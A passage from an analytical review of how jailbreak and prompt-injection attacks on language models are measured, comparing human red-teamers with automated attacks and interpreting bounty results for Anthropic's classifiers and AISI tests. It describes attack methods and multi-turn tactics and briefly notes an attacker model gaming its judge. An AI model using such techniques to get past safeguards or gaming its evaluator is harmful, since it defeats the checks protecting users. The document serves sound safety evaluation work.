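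Judge errors also affect the comparison between an attack and the direct request, because answers to jailbreaks are often harder to judge. If a judge wrongly counts more of them as successes than it does answers to direct requests, it will inflate the attack's gain. High overall accuracy can hide this difference in error rates.

### Equal attempts at unequal cost

One objection to matched budgets is that equal numbers of answers don't mean equal effort. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, one final answer per request counted for GCG, the same as for the plain request. But GCG's search ran for 250 steps with 512 candidate suffixes at each, or 128,000 in total. It also needed gradients, the calculations that indicate which changes to the prompt might help. PAIR generated up to nine answers from the target and used one helper model to rewrite the prompts and another to judge the results.

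This is a good reason to report how much computing each attack uses, but it doesn't justify giving the plain request only one try. Matching the attack's full computing use would usually mean giving the plain request more tries. In the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues' GCG needed for one test case, the same processor could probably have generated hundreds of plain answers.

Which resource matters depends on the attacker. Someone using a commercial service pays for each answer and may attract attention by sending the same harmful request 100 times. That person might prefer to spend computing time on an open model at home and send one finished prompt, especially if the prompt works for many requests. Someone running the target on their own computer doesn't have these reasons to limit the number of answers. Attacks also take people's time, which isn't measured by counting answers or processor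 time.

Comparing methods at a single budget can also mislead. On Vicuna, rewriting led DeepInception by 64% to 32% under the original settings. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal. A curve of success against the number of tries, with the plain request on the same axes, would show where each method is ahead. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an even harder baseline, Best-of-N, which makes a small random change to the request on each try.

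### What a fair baseline report should state

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both give reporting recommendations. Applied to the two baselines, they come to roughly the following:

- What counts as success (a non-refusal, an attempt, a policy violation or useful help), with any score threshold.
- Whether the percentage counts answers or requests with at least one success.
- How many answers each baseline and each attack got per request, when the search stopped, and how the researchers chose which answers to judge.
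- The plain request's success rate with one try and with as many tries as the attack, on the same model version and sampling settings.
- What else the attack used, including gradient steps, helper models and any judge that guided its search.
- The final judge's error rates on answers to the plain request and to each attack, checked against human labels.
- Where the requests came from, why complying with them would be harmful, and the result for each one.
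- How much the results changed when the researchers repeated the whole experiment.

Unless a paper reports the result for each request, readers can't tell whether an attack succeeded on requests the model would otherwise refuse or mostly on those it would have answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues' study is careful, but they repeated the plain requests only on Llama 2, didn't formally validate their language-model judge, and ran the full experiment once.

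## Live human red-teamers compared with automated attacks

Equal budgets are even harder to define when the attacker is a person, because human effort is measured in minutes and automated effort in prompts or processor time. Professional red-teamers easily beat six standard automated attacks in 2024, but automated attacks did better in several later studies. The studies differ in how much effort they allowed each side and in how they define "human" and "automated".

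### Thirty minutes with a chat window

The best evidence for human red-teamers comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, an August 2024 study by Scale AI. Its red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 240 standard and contextual requests from HarmBench. Nearly all the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They worked through a chat window, could choose among three temperature settings and had no access to the model's internals.

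Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attempt worked only partly, a second person started again from scratch. A reviewer checked every attempt that a red-teamer called fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, the request went to a third person. Finally, GPT-4o checked the approved jailbreaks using HarmBench's criteria, which removed between 6% and 12% of them.

The six automated attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, AutoPrompt, GPTFuzzer and the Zero-Shot attack. AutoPrompt is an older optimiser that, like GCG, needs access to the model's internals, and GPTFuzzer generates new jailbreak templates. All six ran on HarmBench's default settings and delivered their request in a single message. The team also calculated an any-success score for the six together.

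| Defence | Human red-teamers (%) | Six automated attacks together (%) | Best single automated attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 (developers' own tests) | 0.0 (developers' own tests) |

Human red-teamers beat the combined automated attacks by 43.4 points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. Using the combined score was the right choice, since on DERTA it was almost double the best single attack's score. If the comparison had included only GCG, the human lead on DERTA would have been 53 points.

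The CYGNET row is less reliable because the system was closed and Scale AI ran no automated attacks on it. The zeros for automated attacks come from the paper by CYGNET's developers, who may have used a different system prompt. The researchers warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly.

The same developers' paper reported a 0% success rate for a set of manual jailbreak prompts. A benchmark that used those prompts as its human baseline would have shown people failing every time, although live red-teamers broke the same system on 169 of 240 requests. The different set-ups may explain some of that gap, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

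Automated scores were also a poor guide to how the defences compared. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the six automated attacks, which succeeded on 20 requests against one and 24 against the other, but the human red-teamers succeeded on 57 more requests against LAT than against RR.

### How much of the lead came from turns and retries

The human red-teamers had one large advantage: they could hold a conversation. Of their successful jailbreaks, 91.6% took more than one turn. If that share holds for the 685 successes across the four defences, about 57 took only one message, or 6% of the 960 tests. This is a very loose lower bound on how often the red-teamers could have succeeded with a single message, since nobody had asked them to try.

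Scale AI published many of the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The company left out the models' answers and the most sensitive material. According to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, researchers can apply for access for non-commercial use. Because the dataset contains only successes, no one can calculate a success rate from it. Replaying the conversations on another model also turns them into stored templates.

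Conversation may help more with finding a jailbreak than with delivering it. *M2S* (2025) reports that condensing multi-turn jailbreak conversations into single prompts raised the success rate on many models. This suggests that a red-teamer learns from each answer what the model will accept, and that much of what she learns can fit into one message.

Automated attackers also benefit from conversation. In *FERRET* (2026), human labellers found that an automated attacker had succeeded in 27.4% of 1,000 examples overall, but in only 6% of the single-turn ones. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) showed, in attacks on coding assistants, that automated attackers can hold whole conversations and adapt them to the target. A new comparison would have no good reason to limit the automated attacker to one message.

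Retries are harder to assess. When a reviewer rejected a human jailbreak, another person got a fresh attempt, and the published human rates combine all these attempts. A rejected automated jailbreak counted as a failure, but the automated side had six methods. Most of them made many tries before submitting a prompt, and two could use the model's internals. The standard for success was similar, because a jailbreak on either side needed approval from both a person and GPT-4o.

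The six attacks were probably also weak, since they came from papers published between 2020 and 2023 and nobody had adapted them to the four defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, later tested Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR, with an attacker model that they trained against it. This attacker had a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests, compared with 8.3% for Scale AI's six attacks and 51.7% for its red-teamers.

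Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker far more attempts, with 32 sessions of five for each request, and the defence's published description to work from. The two studies may also have used different requests and base models. But the gap between 8.3% and 100% is so large that the human lead on RR is little evidence about the limits of automation. It shows that people beat those six programs at those settings. The Scale AI researchers also say that their results don't establish that human red teaming is superior.

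### When the human tactic is to ask plainly

Scale AI's red-teamers labelled each successful jailbreak with its main tactic. One of the seven labels was "Direct Request", which meant simply asking for the harmful content. Direct requests were one of three tactics that worked on all four defences. One red-teamer found that they worked extremely well on CYGNET, while another called them pretty much unusable on RR.

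This is consistent with the very low rates that benchmarks report for direct requests, because HarmBench sends each plain request only once. A red-teamer can ask again, reword the request, change the temperature or raise the subject partway through a conversation. A direct-request score therefore gives a minimum success rate only for someone who asks once.

Scale AI didn't test plain requests. The closest substitute is the Zero-Shot attack, whose average success rate in HarmBench was within 1.5 points of the direct request's. In Scale AI's tests, Zero-Shot succeeded on 1.7% of requests against RR, 3.8% against LAT and 16.2% against DERTA. If single plain requests would have done about as well, the red-teamers gained between 50 and 72 points over them. That gain reflects persistence as well as skill. Isolating the skill would have required another group who spent the same half hour making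 only plain requests.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, counted direct requests separately. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased or dangerous answers to extracting a hidden word. The researchers labelled the techniques used in all 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded.

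| Approach | Conversations | Successes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Least successful human family (encoding and obfuscation) | 139 | 13 | 9.4 |
| Most common human family (role play and fiction) | 696 | 105 | 15.1 |
| Most successful human family (misleading context) | 198 | 34 | 17.2 |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5 |

The seven families of human techniques scored 3 to 11 points higher than direct requests. The professionals seem to have made much larger gains, but the students had less experience and a different target, and had to divide two hours among many conversations.

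The no-technique row is also a weaker control than a paired test, because the students chose which approach to use on each task. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, had a 48% success rate, so an approach that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

### What the studies call automated

The students' automatic attacks ranked first, but no program ran during the challenge. The students lacked the time and computing power to optimise prompts, so the organisers let them paste in strings that earlier researchers had optimised and that were known to work on several models. These strings can't adapt to Minerva's answers, so they are closer to stored templates than to GCG running against its target.

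The lead was also small. The automatic attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations, and the best human family's 17.2% rate would have produced about nine successes. Chance could easily account for the difference of three. The 17-point difference from plain asking is harder to explain by chance alone, though differences between tasks might account for part of it.

Some students pasted in DAN prompts instead, which succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). This rate is higher than that of the automatic attacks, but both samples are too small to support a ranking. DAN had been public since about the end of 2022 and still worked on a small Italian model in 2025, which suggests that how quickly a template stops working depends on who trained the model.

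In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) use "automated" in yet another sense, for attacks that a person writes a script to carry out. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to get protected language models to give up secrets or break their rules. They counted each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some attempts, compared with 47.6% of the cases they did entirely by hand.

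More than half of the 347 automated cases were hybrids, in which the user also worked by hand. The hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time and the purely automated cases 76.9%. Perhaps the hybrids succeeded less often because many users turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would mean they were working on harder challenges.

The 22-point gap reflects more than the effect of automation. Users chose whether to automate, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled or determined than a visitor who tries a few prompts and leaves. The researchers' method of classifying sessions also created some of the difference. They started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly were counted as manual.

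Even with these problems, the result is useful because both groups faced the same challenges. In effect, Mulla and colleagues compared people who used scripts with people who did not. Those with scripts did better on most of the 30 challenges, though on several only one or two of them succeeded.

People can also help an automated attack by writing guidance for it in advance. In *RedEvoAgent* (2026), an attacking agent succeeded 77.5% of the time on one target without guidance and 78.3% of the time with guidance written by people. With guidance it had developed from its own earlier attacks, it succeeded 93.2% of the time. These results cover only one target, and a person who writes guidance in advance can't respond to what happens during an attack, so they are weak evidence of how much a person would add by steering the agent live.

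### One attacker or several hundred

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated attack, and the result depends on which people are counted. Both attempted prompt injection, or planting text in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent does something its user didn't ask for. The people were competing in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated attack was a search that used a language model to propose and revise attacks. The people and the program had 29 scenarios in common, most of which paired a model with a defence.

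| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100 |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75 |
| Search program | 69 |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | below 69 |

The first row uses any-success counting, so one success by anyone in the competition was enough. The program had only one run at each scenario, with up to 800 queries and no restarts. Nasr and colleagues expect it would do much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. It would be fairer to compare several hundred people with several hundred runs.

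The best participant beat the program by about two scenarios out of 29, and the other two did worse than the program. Three people are too few to show how a typical red-teamer performs, and anyone who enters all 29 scenarios of a competition is unlikely to be typical.

Averaging over submissions would have given yet another result. Competitors beat every challenge, but in one with a defended GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked. The scoring probably lowered such averages because it rewarded the shortest successful attack, so competitors who had already beaten a challenge had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions that were more likely to fail.

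An appendix to the paper gives two general reasons why such comparisons are difficult. The first is that attackers vary in skill. An open competition attracts experts, beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average entrant may be a much weaker attacker than the ones a company should worry about. Scale AI avoided most of this problem by using trained professionals, though it notes that their skill also varied.

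The second is that a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so counting attempts before the first success makes people look efficient even where the program finished sooner. Nasr and colleagues add that their participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program treated them all alike.

### Time, money and expertise

On Crucible, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, about 59 times as many as the 8.0 in manual sessions. Yet successful manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, but their medians imply 7.7. They attribute the gap partly to the fact that few people would write a script for a challenge they can beat in a couple of minutes, so manual successes include a lot of easy problems.

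For harmful requests, Scale AI's red-teamers took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per successful attack, depending on the defence. With a limit of 30 minutes per request, 240 requests could take up to 120 hours of skilled work per defence, before any second attempts or reviews. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GCG took 20 minutes per test case on a model of similar size. At that rate, the same requests would take 80 hours of processor time, which researchers can spread over many machines overnight.

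Scale AI says human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks and accepts that a comparison at equal cost might have a different result. On DERTA, where the human lead was smallest at 20 points, the money for 120 hours of professional work could plausibly buy enough extra automated attempts to close the gap. More attempts with the same six attacks seem less likely to close the 65-point gap on LAT.

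Equal cost isn't always the right standard, however. A company testing its own model has to cover hundreds of requests, which makes human labour expensive, but someone who wants help with one harmful project needs only a few answers and might spend a week on them. Results obtained under the 30-minute limit therefore understate what a determined person could do with a single request, as Scale AI says.

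In a separate experiment, Scale AI's red-teamers tried to recover biology knowledge from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The red-teamers lacked technical experience in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the limit and ended the work after 240 hours in total. The red-teamers succeeded on 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. Even with the extra time, their success rate was lower than against any of the four HarmBench defences, and the researchers suspect that a specialist would have done better.

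### Stronger attacker models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed existing automated attacks. The most direct evidence that this has changed comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained an attacker model by having it play repeatedly against other models while they learned to resist it. The training used computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

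Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people had attacked the same kinds of agent. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human red-teamers when asked to write a single attack, and did better when it could try its drafts on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human red-teamers or GPT-5.5.

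More attempts don't fully explain GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5. GPT-Red queried the target more often, but it also had a higher success rate when both made the same number of test queries. A related experiment with a different attacker model compared independent attempts with attempts that built on the target's earlier answers, using the same number of queries for each. Building on earlier answers worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

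Three things limit how far this result generalises. OpenAI evaluated its own attacker. The comparison with people covers only prompt injection, although OpenAI built GPT-Red to find jailbreaks as well. Few attackers could afford a training run of that size. The result for GPT-5.5 may matter more in practice, because a general-purpose model matched the competition's entrants without special training.

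Other recent work supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't directly compare people and programs on harmful requests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models attacked other AI systems on their own. The models solved up to 61% of its 70 challenges, and on difficult ones they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. This efficiency figure doesn't show whether the models can solve everything a skilled person can.

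### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested quite different things under the same two names.

| Study | Who the people were | What the automated side was | Which had the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* | Professionals, up to 30 minutes per attempt | Six single-message attacks from 2020–2023 | People |
| Nasr and colleagues | Competition entrants, counted together | One run of a search program | People |
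| Nasr and colleagues | Three individual entrants | One run of a search program | One person beat it, two lost |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Students with two hours each | Ready-made strings pasted in by the students | Automated, by about three successes |
| Mulla and colleagues | Website users working by hand | Website users with scripts | Automated |
| Wallace and colleagues | Competition entrants | A model trained at great expense to attack | Automated |

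Except in the students' challenge, the side that could make more attempts and learn from them usually won. Scale AI's professionals could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to fit everything into one message. Hundreds of competitors were compared with a single run of a search program. On Crucible, the scripts made more attempts, and GPT-Red had trained on an enormous number of practice attacks before it was run on the test scenarios. Skill and effort vary together in these studies, so this pattern doesn't show that only effort matters, but it suggests that the distinction between people and programs is the wrong one for explaining the results.

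The choice of target also affects the comparison. Scale AI picked recent defences that had done well against automated attacks. Their developers could test them against GCG or PAIR before publishing, but not against the professional red-teamers Scale AI later hired. The automated attacks therefore faced models that had, in effect, already been screened against them, which would widen the human lead even if both kinds of attacker were equally good in general. An undefended model would have been a more neutral target, though less interesting for Scale AI's purpose.

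Some kinds of success are also easier for a program to recognise. On Crucible, software could confirm that a user had extracted the secret, and in the prompt-injection tests it could usually check whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. A script can repeat such checks thousands of times with almost no effort. Judging whether an answer gives real help with a harmful request is harder to automate, and a program that relies on an automatic judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar when their trained attacker found ways to raise its score without breaking a defence, so they checked its successes by hand. People who read the answers themselves are less likely to be misled, so we should expect them to keep an advantage for longer on harmful requests than on tasks with a clear right answer.

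The age of the automated attacks may now matter most in this comparison. Scale AI's result is more than two years old, and the attacks it used are even older. None of the later studies in the table repeated its test, in which professionals and programs tried to get harmful answers to the same requests. A repeat would need a 2026 attacker model that can hold a conversation, the same time limits and reviewers for the humans and the model, and a separate score for each red-teamer.

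## What a low human success rate says about how much has been tested

Human-written prompts sometimes score close to zero against a strong model, as the AIM template did on GPT-4 in JailbreakBench. The model may be robust, too little may have been tried, or the prompts may have been old. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence beyond the score, mainly about who attacked the model, for how long and with what range of methods.

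### Three explanations for a score near zero

The case for robustness is strongest when the same attacks work on other models. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks worked on the first two models, the zeros on the other two are evidence about those models' safeguards. Software assembled many of these attacks, but researchers can run the same check on human-written prompts by trying them on a weaker model.

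A low human success rate strengthens the case for automation if it results from limited coverage. Mazeika and colleagues argue that companies rely on manual red teaming, which scales poorly, and that people can't explore the full range of situations a model might meet. A few dozen people, or five templates, can miss whole classes of attack, so a low human score might mostly reflect how little the researchers tried.

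A low human success rate can't support this argument about scale by itself, because the rate will be low whether people have missed attacks that work or there are none to find. To support the argument, someone has to find an attack that people missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered evidence of roughly this kind in February 2026, when it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation also improves coverage only if the program tries different attacks, and in the WildTeaming tests AutoDAN mostly found the same one repeatedly.

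When a low human success rate comes from public templates that are older than the model, the most likely explanation is that the prompts are outdated. As the CYGNET results showed, such a rate is weak evidence of how well skilled people would do. Long campaigns with live red-teamers are much more informative because skilled people write new attacks for the model being tested, so outdated prompts can't explain a success rate of zero.

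### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose *n* independent attackers each have the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 180 attackers all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/180, or about 1.7%. Up to about 170 of 10,000 similar attackers could still succeed. The true number might be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 attackers with no successes.

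Rates far below 1.7% can still matter, because one successful attacker can post a universal jailbreak for everyone else to copy. If one attacker in 1,000 could find such a jailbreak, a test with 180 attackers would find none 84% of the time, but a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include someone who could.

The bound applies only to attackers with about the same skill, time, access and incentives as the testers. It also assumes that the testers fail independently. Testers who read the same forums and start with the same tricks will tend to fail together, so 180 of them provide less information than 180 independent testers would.

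### Two hundred requests in one template

Stored templates violate the independence assumption much more severely. If researchers put HarmBench's 200 standard requests into one template and the model refuses them all, the formula gives 3/200, or 1.5%, which is a fair bound on how often this template would work on other requests of the same kind. But as a test of what people can write, the experiment has a sample size of one. If the model has learned to recognise the template, all 200 prompts fail for the same reason.

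Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. It estimates how many independent tests the prompts are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests in the same template. The correlation is 0 if the choice of template makes no difference and 1 if every template works on either all requests or none.

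The GPT-4 success rates of the four public templates in *Jailbroken*, 75%, 53%, 50% and 0%, give a rough idea of its size. The variance of those rates is 0.075, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.247, so ρ is about 0.3. For 200 requests in one template, that gives

200 / (1 + 199 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

So 200 refusals would provide about as much information as three independent tests. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, using the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers. An estimate of ρ from four templates is crude, and researchers can't estimate ρ at all from a test in which every prompt fails, because the results don't show how closely the outcomes are linked.

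Under the same assumption, spreading the 200 prompts over 20 templates, with ten requests in each, would give about as much information as 54 independent tests. Even that figure would be too high if the templates were near-copies of one another, as many in the Do Anything Now collection were.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic has run some of the best-documented campaigns with live attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence these attackers faced, a pair of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains the filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of the content that they should allow or block.

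The company invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ranged from experienced red-teaming contractors to motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate depends partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

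Participants were asked to find one jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much on a checklist of harmful details as the average answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten questions. With no successes among 183 attackers, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attacker is about 1.6%.

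Counting only reports that succeeded on all ten questions leaves out a good deal of partial success. Nine reports succeeded on at least seven questions. Only four of the 113 reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so at most four could have met the target. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak for some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps.

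Sharma and colleagues chose the strict rule because a person without expertise needs reliable help with many steps and can't check the answers. They offer a simplified calculation, only as an illustration, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps were independent, the chance of detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The argument is reasonable for someone who depends entirely on the model, but weaker for someone who can fill a gap from a textbook or another company's model.

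The researchers also tested a random tenth of the campaign's prompts on several versions of the system, which provides a control for the human score. With both filters, about 0.5% succeeded. On a version of the model without safety training, only about 16% did, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Most of the prompts would therefore have failed even with no safeguards, and the 0.5% should be compared with 16%, not 100%. The model's ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%, so nearly all of the protection came from the filters.

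The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refused everything would have got a perfect score in this campaign.

One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a flaw in how the company had deployed the filters, and didn't count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is sensible in a test of the classifiers, but the jailbreak would have counted as a success in a test of the whole service.

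### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, this time with eight questions, all on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

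This result is consistent with the earlier zero. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is 0.3%, and four people clearing every level is 1.2%. Both are below the first bounty's upper bound of 1.6%. If the true rate in that bounty had been 0.3%, its 183 participants would have had a 58% chance of finding nothing. The comparison is loose because the questions, rules and participants differed. The 339 also seem to be the people who passed the first level, so the success rate among everyone who tried was probably lower.

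The timing is more revealing than the total. If a success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been

(2/7)^4 ≈ 0.7%

Participants had to work through the levels and presumably learned as they went. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Whatever the causes, success became more likely as the week went on, which the formula for independent trials doesn't allow for. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have reported no successes in roughly 2,600 hours, assuming people spread their effort evenly.

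Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept setting them off. But a real attacker might have far longer than a week.

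The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. This error rate is low, but only four people cleared all the levels, so one wrong verdict could have noticeably changed the headline result. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

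### Counting finds per thousand queries

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four versions of the defence. Each bounty again used eight questions about weapons and counted an answer if it got at least half the checklist score of a model without safeguards. The paper's main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. The query count leaves out users who triggered refusals on 5% or less of their queries, since they may have been using the free access for something else.

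| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Jailbreaks for all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None at full detail |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last-generation system follows the 2025 design, with separate filters for inputs and outputs. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. The two-stage system saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier, and the production system makes the first check even cheaper.

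Participants in the first bounty found no universal jailbreak for the 2025 design, but participants in this later testing found four that worked on every question. More testing may not fully explain the difference, because the later version was a new implementation that refused a much smaller share of ordinary traffic than the prototype, and a less cautious filter should be easier to get past.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest robustness of the four systems. The rates point that way, but the counts are very small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce 1.1 universal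 jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the production system is better than the last generation, and the evidence that it is better than the two-stage system is weaker still.

Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic stopped charging participants credits for queries. If participants then sent more queries per hour, the number of finds per thousand queries would fall even if the system were no stronger. But Anthropic also made changes that helped the attackers, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and supplying practice questions with their scoring checklists.

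In this case, it is better to measure the success rate per hour. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so the same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one per 580 hours of similar work.

Tests of the two-stage system show how much the result depends on who is attacking. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bound calculated from the bounty participants' results would not have applied to those experts.

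### A large open competition

Open competitions involve far more attempts than invited bounties. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once against every model. The figures probably come from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI.

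About 3.4% of the attempts worked, but at least one worked on every model. Each model faced around 82,000 attempts on average, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about eight successes. At this scale, whether anyone broke a model no longer helps tell models apart, and the success rates matter more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later used attacks selected from its competition to compare models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that robustness had almost no correlation with scores on a test of general capability (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for under 10% of the variation). A model's general capability is therefore a poor reason to interpret its low attack score as robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference in robustness between models to how much effort companies put into their defences.

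### How long experts need

AISI says in the same report that it found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The time its experts needed is therefore more useful for comparing the systems than whether they succeeded. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, about a 40-fold increase.

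That supports the claim that some safeguards have improved, but the evidence comes from only two systems, and a different team might have taken more or less time. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that it measured only compliance, which doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Jailbreaking times vary a lot with the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A low human success rate on biological requests therefore can't be used to judge a model's safeguards as a whole. AISI testers also found that, even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without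 a jailbreak.

Results from 2026 are similar. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, so the time needed to jailbreak the updated system is unknown.

The team behind these expert hours also uses automated tools, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Comparing its times with those of people who type every prompt themselves would therefore mix the effects of skill and software.

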